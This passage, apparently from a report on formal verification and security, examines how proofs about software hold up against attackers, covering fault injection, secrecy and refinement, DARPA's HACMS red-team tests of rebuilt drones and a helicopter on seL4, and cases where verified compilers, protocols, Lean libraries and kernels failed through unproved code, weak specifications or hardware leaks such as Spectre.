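The limiter's range assumption could therefore hold on every flight for ten years, then fail once someone learns to forge the message. That record would be good evidence about how sensors behave but almost none about what attackers can do. Jaeger and Hardin suggest that the difficulty of an attack is a better measure for security. This helps compare defences, but an assessor cannot multiply it by a sensor's failure rate.

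Engineers should also plan for what the system does when an assumption fails. Kopetz (2004) calls this a "never-give-up" strategy, which the system starts when faults exceed those its designers allowed for. Even the unguarded limiter can recover. If the forged messages stop when the output is at −400, a genuine command of 0 gives a difference of 400, and the output climbs back to −300 in 20 cycles. Nobody designed it to do this, but engineers could specify and prove such a recovery. They would then have the full contract for E and a weaker guarantee for a larger set of environments.

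### Bits flipped on purpose

An attacker with physical access can change stored bits, as radiation can, by disturbing the chip with a laser, an electromagnetic pulse or a glitch in its power supply. Rowhammer needs only software. A program repeatedly reads certain rows of memory until bits change in neighbouring rows, even if it has no permission to write to them.

Engineers study accidental faults by injecting them into a system and observing how many it handles. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) combines such experiments with data on how often the faults occur. Suppose a computer has 8.4 million bits of memory, and flipping any one of 84 of them would be dangerous. A random flip then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous. If radiation flips one bit every 10,000 hours, a dangerous flip occurs about once in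 a billion hours, which might be acceptable. But an attacker who can choose the bit will choose one of the 84, however many others are harmless.

An induced bit flip can also defeat the limiter's guard. Suppose the surface is at 0 and a command of 200 has just passed the guard. Flipping the top bit of `cmd` turns 200 into −32,568, and the surface moves down by 5 units. If a cosmic ray had caused the flip, the next cycle would read a fresh command and correct the error, but an attacker might be able to flip the bit again in every cycle.

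Engineers can include such attacks in an analysis. In *Adversarial Reachability for Program-level Security Analysis*, Ducousso, Bardin and Potet describe an attacker by the kinds of fault available, the maximum number of faults and the point in the program the attacker wants to reach. At each step, the program can either carry out its next instruction or suffer one of the faults. Ordinary analysis is the special case in which the maximum is zero. An attacker who can cause faults can reach every point reachable with inputs alone, and may also reach others.

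In one example, a program compares four digits of a PIN with the correct ones and stores the result. The program rejects every wrong PIN, and standard tools report no problem. But an attacker who can corrupt the stored result is authenticated at once.

Their tool represents a possible fault at an assignment `x = expr` as

x = (fault here ? any value : expr)

and leaves it to a solver to decide where faults would help the attacker. Earlier tools split the analysis into separate paths at every possible fault. On the PIN example, that approach produced 166 paths for one fault and 2,994 for two, and ran out of time above four. The new encoding needed only 9 paths for any number of faults from one to ten.

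Ducousso and colleagues analysed eight versions of a standard PIN checker, seven of which had protections against faults. Five of the eight failed if the attacker could reverse the outcome of a single test, such as turning "not equal" into "equal". The other three resisted one reversal, but all eight failed with two.

Planning for one radiation fault at a time can be reasonable, because two independent strikes during the same short computation are extremely unlikely. Against an attacker, the limit on the number of faults must be based on what equipment and access the attacker needs, and someone who has managed one fault can often manage a second. The method searches for attacks only up to a chosen length of execution, and it cannot yet represent a fault that makes the processor skip an instruction.

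### Secrets and the comparison of runs

A computer that authenticates messages has to keep its key secret, and secrecy is a different kind of property from the limiter's contract. A single run in which the surface moves by 6 units shows that the contract was violated. But if a program outputs 7, nobody can tell whether the 7 depends on the key without knowing what the program outputs when the key is different.

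Noninterference expresses this comparison. For every public input x and any two secrets s and t, it requires that

output(x, s) = output(x, t)

A hyperproperty is a property that compares several runs of a program. Engineers can prove hyperproperties, though it takes more work. According to Murray and van Oorschot, a proof that the small operating system kernel seL4 controls the flow of information between programs took 3.5 person-years.

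Secrecy can disappear during refinement, the process of turning a specification into a program by settling what the specification leaves open. In Jaeger and Hardin's simplest example, the specification says only that an operation returns "true" or "false". A malicious programmer copies a private key into a variable. Each call returns "true" if the variable is even and "false" if it is odd, then halves the variable, dropping any remainder. If the key is 13, four calls return false, true, false, false. With false as 1 and true as 0, the results read backwards are 1101, which is 13 in binary.

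The specification allows the program to answer true or false, whatever the key is. The program answers true if the key is even and false if it is odd. Either answer meets the specification, so the proof of refinement succeeds, even though the answer reveals whether the key is even. CompCert's theorem, behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(S), has the same form as the refinement proved here.

Airbus's contracts offer some protection because they fix every output in every case, leaving no choice of output that could encode a secret. But a program can also leak information through its timing. In another of Jaeger and Hardin's examples, an operation waits 10 units of time if the stored password is below a guess and 20 otherwise. A tool such as aiT would accept both delays because it computes only an upper bound on the running time.

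A compiler can introduce a leak that nobody intended. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, cites research showing that several optimisations preserve a program's meaning but can expose its secrets. For instance, a program may overwrite a key with zeros after using it. A compiler may remove that step because nothing reads the zeros, which leaves the key in memory. CompCert's theorem would not rule this out, because its definition of behaviour excludes ordinary writes to memory.

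This is a limited problem for most flight control software, because the main requirement is that the control surfaces move correctly, and refinement generally preserves such requirements. Secrecy matters more for keys and military data.

### The fine print

Murray and van Oorschot compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, which few people read until something goes wrong. They sort the assumptions by how much control engineers have over them. Engineers can enforce some when they install the system. For example, seL4's information-flow proof requires them to disable normal delivery of hardware interrupts. Engineers cannot control the attacker's abilities, and Murray and van Oorschot warn that a team may be tempted to complete a difficult proof by assuming a weaker attacker. Engineers also cannot control whether the hardware matches its documentation. A Rowhammer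 attack exploits such a mismatch, so the theorem about the program remains true but no longer applies to the machine.

Even experts find it hard to work out what a proof guarantees and what assumptions it depends on. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. In another project, the assumptions were spread through a processor model about 7,000 lines long. The model did not represent time, so the proof depended on an unstated assumption that an attacker could not measure time.

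Jaeger and Hardin give two examples of assumptions that are easy to overlook. The first involves an airlock whose two doors must never be open together. The method they use checks this rule only at the end of each operation, so a program can open the second door partway through, wait, and lock it again before the check applies.

The second is a device that holds a bank's keys and is designed never to reveal them. It can export one key encrypted with another, and it can decrypt messages. In a model that treats encrypted keys and encrypted messages as different types of data, engineers can prove that no sequence of requests reveals a key. In the real device both are strings of bits, so an attacker can export an encrypted key and then have the device decrypt it as if it were a message.

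Böhme argues that such gaps are unavoidable and lists nine challenges to any guarantee of security. Some concern the choice of property. For example, an Android tool for cropping pictures left the removed part in the file, apparently because nobody had thought to require its deletion. Others concern the model, since an attacker can break its assumptions or work at a level of detail it leaves out. The rest concern people and incentives, including engineers' trust in their own tools. Böhme concludes that we must assume exploitable flaws exist in any sufficiently large software system.

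This conclusion is a sensible working rule, but the nine challenges don't prove it. They show how a guarantee can fail, and each one may or may not apply to a given system. "Sufficiently large" is also undefined, and a guarded limiter of a dozen lines is surely too small to qualify. Böhme does not reject proof, and proposes that engineers attack each system after proving it, add whatever they missed to the model, and prove it again. That cycle would be slower for aircraft, because changing the software can require new certification work.

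The main reply to these criticisms is that a list of assumptions is valuable in itself. Murray and van Oorschot quote Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, as saying that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation" and leaves reviewers with the rest. Someone checking whether an attacker can misuse the limiter only needs to ask who can influence `cmd`, `prev` and the processor, without studying the limiter's branches. A team that relies on tests also makes an assumption, that the software will never reach an untested state in service, which is almost certainly false for any program of realistic size.

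This reply is convincing for assumptions that engineers have written down and someone checks. Murray and van Oorschot observe that few people outside certification laboratories have a reason to check them. Aviation is better placed than most industries, because DO-333 requires a company to justify every assumption behind a proof. But a company might justify the range of an input by citing the sensor's data sheet, which describes what the sensor sends, not what an attacker could send in its place.

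## What happened when hackers attacked a verified aircraft?

Between 2012 and 2017, the American defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which was close to an experiment on whether proofs can stop attackers. DARPA paid one group of engineers to rebuild the software of several vehicles with formal methods, and another group to attack those vehicles before and after the rebuild.

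The aircraft team consisted of Rockwell Collins, Boeing, the software company Galois, the University of Minnesota and the Australian group that had built and formally verified the seL4 kernel. That group's project page, Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, gives the team's budget as $18 million over four and a half years. The researchers tried their techniques on a hobbyist's quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors. Boeing's engineers then applied them to the company's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots.

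The attackers, known as the Red Team, came from Draper Laboratory, the security firm Assured Information Security and Oxford University. In *The HACMS program*, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), who managed the programme, describe an attacker who knows everything about the system, including its source code, but has no physical access to it. They also assume that the hardware works correctly. They concentrated on remote attacks because an attacker can use them on many vehicles at once.

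### The aircraft before the rebuild

The Red Team first had six weeks with the unmodified vehicles, their documents and their source code. While the quadcopter was flying, the attackers connected to it, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the Red Team compromised the quadcopter trivially and in several ways. Its radio link was unencrypted, and flooding it with messages also worked as an attack.

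Attackers compromised the helicopter within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory errors in components from other suppliers. They could then have crashed it or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018). Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to such attacks, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

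Boeing had designed the helicopter for safety rather than security. Its mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and manages the camera, ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux with no barriers between its parts. Anyone who got into one part could reach the rest, and from there the flight computer, which reads the sensors and moves the controls.

### Rebuilding the software

The team gave the quadcopter the same pair of computers and used one plan for both aircraft. Under that plan, the mission computer would pass on a command only if it came from an authorised ground station. The camera software would be unable to interfere with the flight, even if an attacker controlled the software completely.

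The work started from a model of the architecture, which lists the components and every connection between them. Each component has a contract, much like the rate limiter's. A tool called AGREE assumes that the components meet their contracts and tries to prove a contract for the whole system. The engineers must show separately, by model checking or testing, that each component's code meets its contract.

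For example, the helicopter uses a NATO protocol that gives ground stations different levels of control. A station needs level 3 to steer the camera and level 4 to direct the flight. The team proved that, in the model, a navigation command gets through only at level 4. Another tool, Resolute, follows messages through the model and can show that every command reaching the quadcopter's motors has passed through the component that decrypts and authenticates it.

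Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the team's final report, states that two of the model's assumptions are false. The model assumes that components never interrupt one another, and that a new message overwrites the previous one instead of joining a queue. The team argued that the first error is harmless because the properties concern delays, and each of the five modelled components runs for at most 50 microseconds. Even if each had to wait for all the others, it would finish within 250 microseconds, while the periodic components start only every 100,000 microseconds. The team had no comparable argument for the queues, but felt that the results still gave some assurance.

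The engineers wrote most of the critical components in Ivory, a language that Galois designed for the programme. Ivory compiles to C but leaves out the features of C that cause memory errors. It has no null pointers or pointer arithmetic, and every array has a fixed length. An index for a ten-element array can only take values from 0 to 9. The compiler enforces this partly by wrapping numbers round, so an index of 12 would become 2. This prevents the program from writing outside the array, but it may still write to the wrong element, and Boeing's engineers warned that such mistakes are hard to find.

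Fisher and colleagues write that the team proved the quadcopter's software memory-safe. Rockwell Collins is more cautious and says a formal proof that Ivory always produces memory-safe C was still in progress. At that point, the evidence for memory safety was the design of the language, a small compiler that people could inspect, and tests. This evidence is good but weaker than CompCert's theorem, as Rockwell Collins acknowledges. The compiler had also inserted about 2,500 checks for overflow, division by zero and similar errors in the quadcopter's code, and the team still hoped to prove that none of them could fail.

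Beneath these components, seL4 keeps the parts of the mission computer apart. It has to start with the right settings, but a system of this size contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and access rights, far too many to set reliably by hand. A tool called Trusted Build generated the settings and the code that connects the components from the architecture model. For each system, a second tool generated a proof that the access rights match the connections in the system's component description. The proof for the program that sets up these rights at start-up covered a precise model of the program, not its code.

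### What seL4's proofs establish

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and what every other program may do. The seL4 kernel has only about 10,000 lines of C, because drivers, file systems and network software run outside it as ordinary programs. A program can use an object, such as a region of memory or a message channel, only if it holds a capability, which combines a reference to the object with a set of access rights. The kernel stores the capabilities where programs cannot alter them.

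The central proof has the same form as CompCert's theorem and shows that the C code does only what an abstract specification of the kernel allows. Klein and colleagues describe three security properties that build on it. No program can gain more authority than the access policy predicts, change data that the policy does not let it change, or learn about another program without permission. The last property requires a stricter configuration and does not cover leaks through timing. For one family of ARM processors, the group extended the proofs to the machine code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted.

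Together these properties provide isolation, the guarantee that one component can affect or read another only through permitted channels. Suppose the policy lets the camera software interact with the rest of the system only by sending messages to the mission manager. The guarantee holds for every program that could run in the camera's compartment, including one that an attacker writes, so taking over the camera does not break any assumption of the proof. This makes isolation much more useful against attack than the proof of the unguarded rate limiter, which failed when someone sent a command outside the expected range.

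Most of the remaining assumptions concern hardware. The proofs assume that the processor handles its caches and memory protection correctly, so they do not cover attacks such as Rowhammer. Some devices can also write to memory without going through the processor. Newer boards have a unit that restricts such devices, but the team had specified its behaviour without including it in the verification. The team also calculated that no kernel operation takes longer than a millisecond in the configurations it used. It could do this only for an older ARM processor, because ARM had stopped publishing the details that the analysis needs, so the result may not hold for the newer processors on the vehicles.

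The proofs also apply only to particular versions of the kernel, and the helicopter flew with a version of seL4 whose code nobody had fully proved. Its mission computer had an Intel processor, and about half of seL4's code had to change between ARM and Intel's 32-bit design. When the project ended, the proof for 64-bit Intel processors covered the kernel's detailed design, but the step from that design to the C code still relied on unproved assumptions. The quadcopter's ARM version had a proof of functional correctness down to the C code, including the new functions for running Linux inside a compartment.

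Murray and van Oorschot reported that the information-flow proof alone took 3.5 person-years. The 18 million dollars paid for two rebuilt aircraft, new tools and new versions of the kernel, but the team started with a kernel that its Australian members had already verified. Klein and colleagues write that engineers can now build high-assurance systems on seL4 for less than the cost of traditional testing. This is plausible for a team that reuses the existing proof on a supported processor, but a team that had to produce its own proof would have very different costs.

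### Moving an existing helicopter onto seL4

The researchers replaced all of the quadcopter's flight software, but Boeing could not do this with a working helicopter, so its engineers moved the mission software onto seL4 in stages. They first ran all of it, along with its Linux system, inside one virtual machine, a compartment that imitates a complete computer. Klein and colleagues point out that this step adds no security by itself, because an attacker inside the virtual machine still has access to everything the old software had.

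The benefit came from dividing the software. Boeing separated the flight control functions from the camera functions and rewrote the flight control functions in Ivory to run directly on seL4. The camera software and the data recorder stayed on Linux, each in its own compartment. The engineers also added new features, including ground station authentication and a geofence, which keeps the aircraft inside a permitted rectangle.

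### Six weeks with the source code

The Red Team retested the aircraft after each of the programme's three 18-month phases. It had the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and binaries. Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that its members also took part in design meetings. After the first phase, the team had six weeks to disrupt the quadcopter by radio and failed.

In later tests, the attackers started with full administrator rights in the camera's Linux compartment, as if they had already broken into it, and could run any program there. Fisher told Big Think that after six weeks with the helicopter, all they could do was crash their own process, which the rest of the system then restarted.

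Cofer and colleagues report that the Red Team found no exploitable vulnerability in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft. They quote the team's final verdict that the verified components had shown no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breach of isolation. This result fits the theory, since memory-safe code and a verified kernel should prevent these kinds of failure.

*The Fracture Project* (2017), the attackers' own account from Draper Laboratory, credits the builders with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important classes of attack, but says that vulnerabilities remained in the systems at the end. It also says that the programme had ruled some of the original weaknesses out of scope, and that tests between phases had exposed many others, which the builders then removed. The two accounts are compatible if the remaining weaknesses were in old software or were of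 kinds the programme had excluded. But the final aircraft owed their resistance to repeated attack and repair as well as to the methods used to build them.

While examining software written in Ivory, a Red Team tester discovered a replay attack, in which someone records a genuine message and sends it again later. The proof guaranteed that the quadcopter drops every message that is malformed or fails authentication, but a recorded message can pass both checks because an authorised operator originally sent it. Ruling out replays also requires that each message be new. Draper Laboratory later showed that a model checker could find the same attack in a model extracted from the C code, so the tools could detect the problem once someone knew to check for it.

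### Attacks in the air

The helicopter's final demonstration took place on 9 February 2017 at Boeing's site in Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board who could override the computers. Two months later the team demonstrated the quadcopter in Virginia. Each attack started from a part of the aircraft that the attacker was assumed to have already compromised.

| Attack | Unprotected software | Rebuilt software | What stopped the attack |
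|---|---|---|---|
| Virus from a maintenance device plugged into the helicopter | Disabled the camera | Stayed in the data recorder's compartment | Isolation |
| False target position from the helicopter's camera software | Not part of the plan | Helicopter circled inside the permitted area | Geofence |
| Takeover attempt from the quadcopter's camera compartment | Attackers replaced the encryption keys and flew the drone away | Attackers crashed only their own compartment | Isolation |

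Isolation could not have stopped the false target position, because the camera software sent it over a channel it was allowed to use. In one flight mode the helicopter circles whatever point the camera is looking at, so malicious camera software can lead it away by reporting a series of plausible positions. Boeing's engineers had foreseen this and added a check on the aircraft's position and speed, which does the same job as the guard on the rate limiter.

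According to the final report, the attacks during the flight were prepared in advance, one by the Red Team and one by Boeing, and a review board had approved the test plan. DARPA's account makes the flight sound more like an open contest, with two test pilots on board while the Red Team attempted to hack the helicopter. The demonstration showed that the defences worked on a real aircraft without disturbing its flight, but the six-week tests are much better evidence of what a determined attacker could find.

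Boeing demonstrated one attack in a simulator because it was too dangerous to try in flight. The flight computer responds less strongly to errors when the helicopter is on the ground, so an attacker can cause a loss of control by making the computer register a landing while the helicopter is still in the air. A tool generated a new version of the algorithm through formally verified steps. This version gave the right answer when a simulated attack caused a floating-point error, but the engineers left it out of the software they flew.

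### The challenge at DEF CON

On 6 August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, and invited attendees to break into it. Safety rules required DARPA to disable the drone's ability to fly. Nobody succeeded in breaking in, according to the programme manager quoted in Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. Attendees had full control of the camera software but could not reach the flight commands from it. Gernot Heiser (2021), a member of the seL4 group, announced that the kernel had defeated the hackers "comprehensively".

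The convention result adds little to the earlier ones. A convention lasts a few days, and neither account says how many people tried, for how long or how skilled they were. Someone who did find a flaw in a military-grade system might also have reasons to keep it private or sell it. The Red Team's failure is stronger evidence because the team had worked with the source code for weeks at a time.

### How much the failed attacks prove

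Suppose an assessor believes before a test that there is an even chance that the rebuilt software contains an exploitable flaw, and that the Red Team would find such a flaw 70 per cent of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance that a flaw exists falls to

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 0.23

The test has cut the assessor's doubt by more than half, to nearly one in four. Repeating it with the same people would reduce the doubt by less than the formula suggests, since they would probably overlook the same things. Nobody knows the true value of the 70 per cent either. The Red Team hacked the original helicopter in an hour, so it finds easy flaws quickly, but that is little evidence of its chances of finding a subtle one. DARPA's statement that the system "has yet to be successfully hacked" is similarly limited, because its value as evidence depends on how many capable people have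 tried.

It is even harder to say how much of the improvement came from proof, because the rebuilt aircraft differed from the originals in many other ways. Ordinary encryption and authentication would have stopped the first hijacking of the quadcopter. Memory-safe languages prevent memory errors like the ones that let the attackers into the helicopter, and dividing software into compartments limits the damage from any break-in. Engineers can do all of this without proving anything. To measure the effect of proof, DARPA would have needed a third version of each aircraft, with the same architecture and encryption as the rebuilt one but an unproved kernel.

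The quadcopter demonstration in Virginia came closest to this comparison. The unprotected version also ran its camera software in a virtual machine, but a flaw let the attackers read and change memory outside the virtual machine, where they found the keys. A single failure of isolation can therefore compromise the whole aircraft, and a proof is the best available way to rule out such flaws in the kernel. But the unprotected version was used to show what such a flaw can do, so the result doesn't show how often an unproved kernel would have one.

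A large share of the software had no proof at all.

| Part | Quadcopter | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel of the mission computer | seL4, proved down to the C code | seL4, proof of the C code unfinished |
| Operating system of the flight computer | eChronos, partly verified | VxWorks, unverified |
| Flight control code | Ivory | Ivory for navigation, older C for the innermost control loop |
| Communication drivers on the mission computer | Unproved C | Unproved C |
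| Trusted Build tool | Mostly unproved | Mostly unproved |

Cofer and colleagues had little choice but to run VxWorks, a commercial operating system, on the flight computer, because seL4 did not support its processor. They defend using it by arguing that the flight computer can be reached from outside only through the mission computer and seL4. This holds for attacks that arrive through the ground station or the camera. But the flight computer also reads its own sensors, including satellite navigation. A forged navigation signal would reach it without passing through seL4, and the isolation proof does not cover what would happen next.

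The communication drivers handle only encrypted traffic. An attacker who takes over the network driver can alter or invent messages, but an attacker without the key can't make them pass authentication. This defence is convincing if the component that checks the messages is correct. Klein and colleagues assume strong and correct cryptography in their analysis.

The project's own experience gives reason for caution about Trusted Build, whose transformations the team argued were simple enough for people to check. Trusted Build and the Ivory compiler each generated a description of the same data structure, and in one case, one description gave a text field 67 bytes while the other gave it 300. A function that cleared the field therefore wrote more than 230 bytes past its end and overwrote the address the program was supposed to return to. Ivory is designed to prevent this kind of error, called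 a buffer overflow, but it arose here because each tool followed its own description. The engineers noticed because the program crashed. The team lost several months to mismatches of this kind and to faulty drivers.

The guarantees never covered two kinds of attack. Nobody can stop an enemy from jamming a radio link, so the team did not guarantee that commands would arrive, but required the aircraft to switch to a safe behaviour when it loses contact. The team also assumed that an authorised operator may give any order, including one that destroys the aircraft. An attacker who steals an operator's identity therefore has complete control, and Cofer and colleagues say there is no straightforward remedy. Both exclusions are reasonable for a military drone, which a commander may want to sacrifice, but they would be much harder to accept on an airliner.

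Klein and colleagues acknowledge that they had only an informal argument linking their theorems about the kernel and its configuration to the security of the whole aircraft. The method also works only for properties that the architecture can enforce, such as "only authenticated commands reach the flight computer". If security depends on what many large components compute, each needs its own proof and the method no longer saves effort. Their main response is that such properties still cover a great deal, because engineers can protect a small critical part and leave the rest as it is. The helicopter supports this, since Boeing's own engineers did most of the work and the old Linux software kept running, even though everyone assumed that attackers could break into it.

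### From one helicopter to teams of drones

HACMS also protected ground vehicles, and DARPA says it has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. The US Congress named HACMS in a defence act that directed the Department of Defense to study such methods. The seL4 group moved on to another DARPA project, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE). DARPA (2024) listed nine current programmes that use formal methods, including Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS).

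Under PROVERS, Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, is putting seL4 beneath software that lets several drones carry out a mission together. An operator sets the goal, and the drones divide the work and steer accordingly. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports that this software ran unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4 and completed a surveillance mission. The test connected a real computer board to a simulation of the rest of the system, and the simulated drones flew as they had in an earlier flight demonstration.

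The software needs several processor cores to run at full speed, but seL4's multicore support was still under development, so the team ran one part of the software on seL4 and the rest in the simulation. The software had not yet moved to the flight hardware, and Cofer reports no attack on the system.

This is roughly where Boeing's helicopter stood after its first stage, with the old software in a compartment and most of the security work still to do. Isolation already limits the software to a single monitored connection, but the commands that steer the drone travel over that connection. Collins plans to add a firewall, a guard that filters messages and a monitor that watches for abnormal behaviour. Without such checks, an attacker who took over the mission software could send the autopilot any command that the software can.

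## How has verified software failed under attack or hostile testing?

Few people have had a chance to attack a verified helicopter, but many have tested verified compilers, libraries and kernels, and some have found flaws. For each flaw, it matters whether the theorem was false or did not cover what failed. A false theorem would cast doubt on proof itself, but if the theorem was true and did not apply, engineers learn which assumptions to check.

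### Unproved code beside proved code

For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random but valid programs. If the same program behaves differently when built with different compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

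Csmith also caught CompCert generating wrong code. This did not contradict CompCert's theorem, because the errors were in unproved parts, mainly the front end, which prepares the source program for the proved passes. Csmith found middle-end errors in every other compiler, but about six years of processor time revealed none in CompCert's middle end, the part that optimises the program.

This comes close to the controlled comparison that DARPA's helicopter programme lacked, because verified and unverified compilers went through the same kind of test. The comparison slightly favours CompCert, which attempts fewer optimisations than its main rivals and so has fewer chances for bugs.

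In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, programs that run on several computers and keep their data consistent. The developers had proved that the protocols work even when the network loses or repeats messages. Fonseca's team found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved code to the network and the disk. One system, for example, could lose data if a server crashed while saving its state. Three bugs were in the specifications, and two were in the proof tools, which could report success for a proof they had not completed.

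A more recent case involves Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Ten AI agents used it to write and prove lean-zip, a library that compresses files. One of its main theorems covers any data smaller than a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

Gopinathan (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, removed the theorems and documentation from a verified library so that an AI agent would not know it was verified, then told the agent to attack it. The agent used fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of distorted inputs. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers made 105,823,818 runs and found no memory error in the code that Lean had generated from the library.

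They did find a flaw in the code that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. That code reads a size from the file and requests that much memory without checking the size against the file's actual length, so a tiny file with a recorded size of several exabytes crashes the program.

The other flaw was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If n is close to 2⁶⁴, the sum wraps round to a small number, and the program writes far more data than the reserved space can hold. This is the same kind of overflow as in the averaging function, but it occurred in the trusted base.

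Neither flaw made the theorem false, but the theorem covers only files that the library's own compressor produced, and an attacker would send a file that no compressor produced. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. Lean's rules against reading outside an array therefore probably contributed at least as much as the theorem to the clean result on hostile files. The 105 million runs also cannot exclude a rare flaw, and an attacker needs only one input that triggers it. Even if the runs had been independent random samples, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about one input in 35 million causes a memory error.

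Users of a library advertised as verified may not know which parts of the code the proof covers. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's cryptographic libraries, and the two companies have argued about them in public. Such libraries mix proved and unproved code, so the number of vulnerabilities does not show that any proof failed.

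### True theorems about the wrong thing

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could undermine WPA2, then the standard protection for Wi-Fi. WPA2 begins with a handshake that gives a device and an access point a fresh key. Other researchers had proved more than ten years earlier that the key stays secret and that each side is talking to the right partner, and both theorems remain true despite the attack.

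After the handshake, the sender combines each message with a stream of bits, k, computed from the key and a counter. The method is safe only if the sender never uses the same counter value twice with the same key. Because radio messages can get lost, the handshake allows the access point to repeat them. Many devices responded to a repeated message by installing the same key again and setting the counter back to its starting value. Two messages m₁ and m₂ could then use the same stream. If ⊕ stands for combining two strings bit by bit, the encrypted versions c₁ and c₂ satisfy

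c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The keystream cancels out, so anyone who can guess one message can calculate the other. The proofs did not model when a device installs its key, and no one had required that it do so only once. The replay attack on DARPA's quadcopter had a similar cause. In both cases, the attacker repeated a genuine message, and the proved properties did not rule out the result.

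Sometimes the specification leaves out what the attacker can do. Sancus and VRASED are security designs for small embedded chips, each with published proofs. *Guarantees in Software Security* (Böhme, 2024) describes how Bognar and colleagues defeated them. They identified seven attacker capabilities that the proofs did not model and nine assumptions that they showed an attacker could exploit, such as the assumption that software inside the protected area cannot interfere with interrupts.

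Böhme cites two errors that Kang and colleagues found even in CompCert's proved passes. The original theorem covered only programs compiled in one piece, but developers normally compile each source file separately and link the results. When they did, a proved analysis could give a wrong result and lead the compiler to produce a faulty program. CompCert's developers have since extended the theorem to separate compilation, which matters for avionics because large flight programs consist of many files.

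The other error is more troubling because it meant the theorem did not hold for the real compiler. The proof of a helper function relied on an axiom, a statement accepted without proof, and the axiom was false. As a result, the compiled program could compute a different result from the one its source code specified. This is the clearest exception in this group to the rule that proved code satisfies its theorem, although the fault came from an axiom that nobody had proved.

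Mathematicians who use Lean also have difficulty checking what a theorem means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers with n at least 3. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake would be noticed quickly, since a false statement should be impossible to prove. An error that makes a statement too weak is harder to notice because the statement can still be proved, as it could be for a rate limiter that never moves the surface.

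Xena also examined 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that Lean had checked the code could easily assume it.

Harald Ruess and Natarajan Shankar of SRI International consider specifications the weakest point of formal methods. In *Shift left / Shift up* (2025), they write that errors occur at least as often in specifications as in the programs written from them. They give no figures, but their view matches Rushby's on safety-critical systems.

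### Hardware below the model

Suppose a program reads element i of a ten-element array only after checking that i is less than 10. A modern processor may predict that the check will succeed and read the element early. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the result, so a proof about the program still holds. But the early read has changed which data is in the processor's cache, a small fast memory, and another program can detect the change by timing its own reads. Researchers published this class of leak in 2018 under the name Spectre.

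The information-flow proof for the seL4 kernel, which is five years older than the Spectre attack, never covered leaks through timing. Böhme therefore goes too far in writing that Spectre "violates the verified property" of seL4. The theorem is still true, but it does not give users the secrecy that the word "isolation" suggests.

A timing leak cannot move a control surface directly, but it could help an attacker control the aircraft. In DARPA's design, the camera software ran on the same computer as the component that authenticated commands. If hostile camera software could learn the authentication key by timing, an attacker could use the key to forge commands, and the component would correctly accept them.

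Qian Ge, Gernot Heiser and colleagues responded in 2019 with mechanisms called time protection, which they built into an experimental version of seL4. This version gives each program its own part of the larger caches and its own copy of the kernel, so that programs do not compete for the same space. Smaller caches and the processor's prediction records are too small to divide, so the kernel clears them whenever it switches programs.

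Clearing the caches can itself reveal something, because it takes longer if the previous program changed a lot of data. If the switch takes between 20 and 60 microseconds, the next program could learn from its starting time how busy the last one had been. The kernel therefore makes every switch last 60 microseconds. This wastes some processor time, which may be tolerable in avionics, where engineers already reserve time for the worst case.

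Time protection needs a processor that lets the kernel clear everything that could leak, and Heiser's group found that common processors did not. The group and its colleagues later added a suitable instruction to an open-source processor. In 2023 the group published a formal model of the mechanisms and the hardware they need, designed to connect with seL4's existing information-flow proof. This was progress, but it fell well short of a proof of the kernel's C code on a processor that aircraft makers already use. Programs running at the same time on different cores can also slow each other down through shared memory connections, and clearing and waiting when the kernel switches between programs do not prevent this.

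### Flaws in the proof checker

A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof with a program called a kernel, which is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. If the kernel is correct, nobody needs to trust the person or AI system that wrote the proof. In 2026, people using AI models found a series of flaws in Lean's kernel.

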